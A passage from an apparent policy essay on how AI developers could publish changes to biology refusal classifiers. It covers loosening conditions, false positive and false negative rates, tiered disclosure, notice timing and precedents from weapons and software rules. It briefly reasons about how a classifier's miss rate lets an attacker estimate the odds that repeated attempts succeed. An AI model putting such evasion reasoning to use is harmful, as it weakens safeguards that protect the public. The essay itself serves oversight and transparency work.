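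A developer could also set a concrete condition for loosening its policy. For example, it could promise to replace its biology classifier once a new one catches at least as many requests from a private harmful set as the current one does, and blocks no more than 1% of questions from school and nursing textbooks. Biologists would know what the developer was waiting for, and attackers would see neither the harmful requests nor the rules. The promise would need an exception for new evidence, so that the developer doesn't have to loosen anything just after someone finds a serious jailbreak.

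Developers and biosecurity groups already publish topic categories. SecureBio, for example, names the broad themes of its tests but keeps most of the prompts private. Outsiders can reasonably ask developers for the level of detail found in a university prospectus. "Toxicology" is safe to print, but a technique for altering a particular toxin may not be. Anthropic could have cleared up the uncertainty about ordinary chemistry with one sentence at this level of detail.

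Error rates take the most work to measure. A classifier that catches all of 300 harmful test requests probably has a false negative rate below about 1%, but showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests. SecureBio used 15 specialists to write 542 prompts, so writing 3,000 would be a big project for a small company, though not for OpenAI or Anthropic.

A precise false negative rate could help an attacker a little, because they could use it to judge whether repeated attempts were likely to work. If a classifier misses 3% of disguised requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 78% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). In practice the attempts would not be independent, and 50 blocked requests about a pathogen should attract attention. To be careful, a developer could still publish a range, such as "at least 95% caught before and after", and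 give regulators the exact figures.

Developers can publish the overall false positive rate without such caution, because it measures only how often harmless requests are blocked. They should give the rates themselves as well as the percentage cut. Falls from 20% to 3% and from 2% to 0.3% are both cuts of 85%, but before the change, a biology teacher would find the first classifier unusable and the second only occasionally annoying.

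The date a change takes effect is the easiest item for a developer to publish, but even this can be unclear. The Next Web reported that Anthropic announced the August update on Thursday, 6 August, but Anthropic's post is dated 7 August. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services had no date for their versions. Constantinides and Quick got different answers in the same week. A dated entry for each service would help researchers in that position tell a change of policy from an inconsistent classifier.

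Anthropic has set decision dates for applications before. It planned to choose participants for its AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free use of its models, on the first Monday of each month, according to BusinessGhana's *Anthropic launches a program to support scientific research*. The selection includes a biosecurity check. Vetting someone for a less restricted model is harder, so a developer might promise to decide most applications within 30 days and tell the remaining applicants that it needs longer.

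The same programme is a poor precedent for appeals. Anthropic calls its decisions "final and binding" in the official rules and says on its help page that it cannot reply individually to unapproved applicants. This is reasonable for free credits worth up to $20,000, because a rejected researcher can buy credits instead. A vaccine laboratory that is refused access to a Mythos model has a stronger claim to a reply and a review of the decision, because it cannot buy that access.

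An appeal process carries some risk, because a malicious applicant could appeal repeatedly and learn from each explanation what to change. The reviewer could limit this risk by giving only a general reason, such as "we could not verify your institution".

Developers would probably receive too many individual appeals against blocked questions to answer each one. Anthropic offers a "Send feedback" option for these appeals and says the reports help it narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't promise a reply. Developers could instead accept batches of blocked but harmless questions from professional societies and publish how many they unblocked.

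### Different levels of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) offers a way to decide who should see which details of tests for dangerous biological abilities. The right-hand column of this table applies the same approach to changes in refusal policy.

| Who sees the information | What the Forum would share about a test | What a developer could share about a refusal change |
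|---|---|---|
| The public | The research question, field, general methods, main findings and limitations | Dates, subjects, reasons, overall error rates and the next review |
| Trusted experts, other developers and relevant agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation of results | False negative rates by topic and how the developer built the test set |
| The developer and, where appropriate, government | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets | Harmful test prompts, sensitive parts of the rulebook and working jailbreaks |

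Under the Forum's scheme, the right level of disclosure can depend on the result. Developers would normally say publicly which models they tested, but not if doing so would direct attackers to a model with a serious weakness. A developer could therefore have good reason not to disclose that a classifier had started missing harmful requests, even though that is when the public would most want to know.

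The Forum partly addresses this problem by suggesting that a developer can share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Developers could adopt the same rule for classifiers and publish a short account of a past weakness once the details no longer help anyone get past the classifier.

The Forum also reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and showing the evidence is less dangerous if the claim is correct. A developer that loosens its refusals makes a related claim, that the new classifier still catches dangerous requests. It should therefore publish more evidence when it loosens refusals than when it tightens them, even if it keeps the harmful prompts private.

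Anthropic has already used graded disclosure. Leong reports that Anthropic withheld the names of scientists and institutions from its September report on misuse, because exposure could harm legitimate research, but shared its findings with governments, safety organisations and other companies. When Fable 5 returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic said that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

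That second example would be more convincing if CAISI had published a sentence or two of its own. Under the Forum's scheme, a developer could choose which experts to trust and then summarise their views itself. A regulator or an independent auditor with a right to see the evidence would be a better check.

### Four ways to promise a change

A developer that expects to loosen a rule can name a date, state a condition, schedule a review or say "soon".

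A fixed date suits changes that a company largely controls, such as a price, but even such dates can be disrupted. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from subscription plans on 23 June, but the export control order had already taken the model offline.

A fixed date for a safety change puts pressure on testing. Suppose a developer has promised to unblock clinical questions on 1 August, and on 25 July it finds that the new classifier misses twice as many harmful requests as the old one. It must either break a public promise or release a worse classifier. Staff who expect that choice may be tempted to run fewer tests or to interpret an ambiguous result generously.

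Stated conditions avoid this pressure but can be too vague to check, like Anthropic's condition in April that its safeguards be strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse". A precise condition can also be inadequate if the developer tunes its classifier on requests so similar to the test set that passing is weak evidence that the classifier works. And if the condition has no date, the developer may never test whether it has met it.

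In a dated review, the developer promises to examine a rule by a certain day but doesn't promise to loosen it, so safety staff can report a bad result without breaking the promise. But the review may become a formality, with the developer concluding every three months that more work is needed. Outsiders can at least see this happening if the developer has to publish each result with its reasons.

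A developer that says "soon" commits to almost nothing, because there is no date by which it can be proved wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic's statement that some biologists would get access "in the coming weeks" was of little help to a laboratory head deciding whether to pay for six months of another tool. Anthropic may have given no date because it didn't know one, but it could have expressed its uncertainty more usefully, for example by saying that applications had an even chance of opening by September and a 90% chance by December.

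Developers tend to use open-ended language about safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, as saying at the launch that the company was "working actively" on improving them. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and said he hoped the company could tune them over time.

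A developer could launch with broad blocks and still commit to a condition and a review date. It might write: "By 1 October we will test a new biology classifier against the conditions below and publish the result within a week. We will deploy it if it passes; otherwise, we will explain why it failed and set another date." Scientists would then know when to expect a result, and the developer could keep its promise without releasing an unsafe classifier.

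### Notice before and after a change

If a developer announces that it will block a group of virology questions next Monday, anyone who wants the answers for a harmful purpose can collect them before then. When a developer needs to tighten its policy urgently, as when it fixes a jailbreak, it should therefore change the classifier first and announce the change afterwards.

A developer can still tell users about a change quickly. When Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity classifier in July, it warned in the same announcement that the new version would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. For a change in biology, a developer could similarly publish one line that day and a fuller explanation once the weakness is fixed.

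Planned tightening is sometimes less urgent. If the older model will remain available, a developer can announce in advance that a new model will have stricter biology blocks. With such notice, a laboratory using Opus 5 could have decided before Opus 5.5 came out whether to stay with the older model, and attackers would have gained no new opportunity.

A developer can announce a loosening in advance because nobody gains by rushing to ask questions that are still blocked. Advance notice lets laboratories plan their work and outside testers measure the old classifier before it changes. SecureBio argues that system cards soon go out of date because developers keep adjusting safeguards after release, and that only repeated measurement shows how the safeguards currently perform. With a week's notice of the August update, testers could have run the same questions before and after it to check Anthropic's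 85% figure.

With a week's notice, users would keep running into blocks that the developer was ready to remove. The developer should also finish its safety tests before announcing the date, or the notice will create the same pressure as any other fixed date. If a week seems too long, the developer could tell a few independent testers in advance and the public on the day of the change.

A visible notice answers only some of the objections researchers raised to Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an "under the table fashion", Goldman reports. A notice answers that complaint about secrecy. It does not answer the objection of Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought the policy lent support to the argument that companies exaggerate AI dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour.

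Publishing criteria and timelines does not address the objection raised by Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. He argued that concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows science down, whether or not the company is open about it. Biologists who think the restrictions themselves are wrong could make the same objection to a classifier even if it were perfectly documented.

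### Comparisons with older rules

Governments and software companies have dealt with similar problems for decades. The United States keeps a public list of "select agents", dangerous germs and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register. Under a 2002 law, the health department must review its part of the list at least every two years, using criteria such as how contagious an agent is and whether treatments exist. It usually invites comments on proposed changes before they take effect. But in November 2021, it added certain laboratory-made hybrids of two SARS coronaviruses immediately and took comments afterwards.

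This is a good precedent for published criteria, dated reviews and faster action when tightening. It also shows that a government can name dangerous germs in public without defeating the purpose of its controls. Laboratories have to know the names to obey the law, and knowing that a virus is on the list does not help anyone obtain it. But knowing a classifier's exact boundary could help someone evade it. Two years is also far too long between reviews of a classifier that a company may retrain every few weeks.

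Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention changed its lists of controlled chemicals, called schedules, for the first time in November 2019, after the March 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Governments and chemical companies had more than six months after the decision to adjust their laws and records.

A developer could publish the categories and the date of effect together, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but it should not copy the Convention's waiting period for urgent changes. The Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so using nerve agents as weapons remained illegal during the delay. If an AI developer waited six months to add a topic to its classifier, the model could keep answering dangerous questions about it.

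Security researchers use deadlines to pressure software companies. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release its fix, and Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk. Since 2025, Project Zero has also announced the affected product and the deadline soon after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

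The early announcements are a useful model for graded disclosure, but the deadline is a poor fit for biology. A software company can usually close a flaw with an update, after which the published details matter less. An AI developer may have no complete fix for a jailbreak, and if publishing it helps someone obtain dangerous biological information, that person keeps the information even if the developer later fixes the jailbreak.

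A 90-day deadline would work better for over-refusal. A professional society could send a developer 100 harmless questions that its model blocks, wait 90 days and then publish how many the model still blocked. A developer that missed the deadline would be embarrassed, but it would not have to lift a safeguard before it was ready to.

### A model change notice

A developer could put the main facts about a refusal change on one page. The notice below covers the Fable 5 biology update that Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026. It draws on the announcement and the help page, which gives the effective date. "Partly" means that Anthropic addressed the item but left out something a reader would need.

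Anthropic could have filled several of the gaps with a sentence each, for example by stating the status of chemistry and giving a date for the next review. Publishing false negative rates would have needed more care, and the opening date of the access programme depended partly on the US government.

**Change notice: biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5**

| Item | Entry for the August 2026 update | Did Anthropic publish it? |
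|---|---|---|
| What changed | A rewritten rulebook and a retrained biology classifier | Yes |
| Reason | The launch classifier was deliberately broad, and the new one better separates harmless from dual-use requests | Yes |
| Date of effect | 6 August 2026 in Claude's apps and on its developer platform | Yes, on the help page |
| Date for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services | "To follow" | No |
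| Advance notice | A general aim, stated in June, to narrow the blocks as soon as possible | Partly, with no date |
| Now more widely allowed | Lab results, symptoms, biology for education and more clinical tasks | Yes |
| Still blocked | Dual-use requests, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, plus a safety margin | Yes |
| Chemistry | No statement on whether the rules for ordinary chemistry changed | No |
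| What happens to a blocked request | Opus 5 answers it | Yes |
| Harmless requests blocked, before and after | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks of all kinds | Partly, with no false positive rates |
| Harmful requests missed, before and after | No figures | No |
| Test the classifier had to pass | It still had to "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content | Partly, with no pass mark |
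| Outside check | External experts commented on the new rules | Partly, with no independent test of the result |
| What would lead to further loosening | "Much more to be done" to refine the safeguards | No |
| What would lead to tightening | No statement | No |
| Next review | No date | No |
| Access for professional researchers | A commitment to open trusted access | Partly, with no opening date or response time |
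| Appeal | Users can send feedback | Partly, with no promise of a reply |
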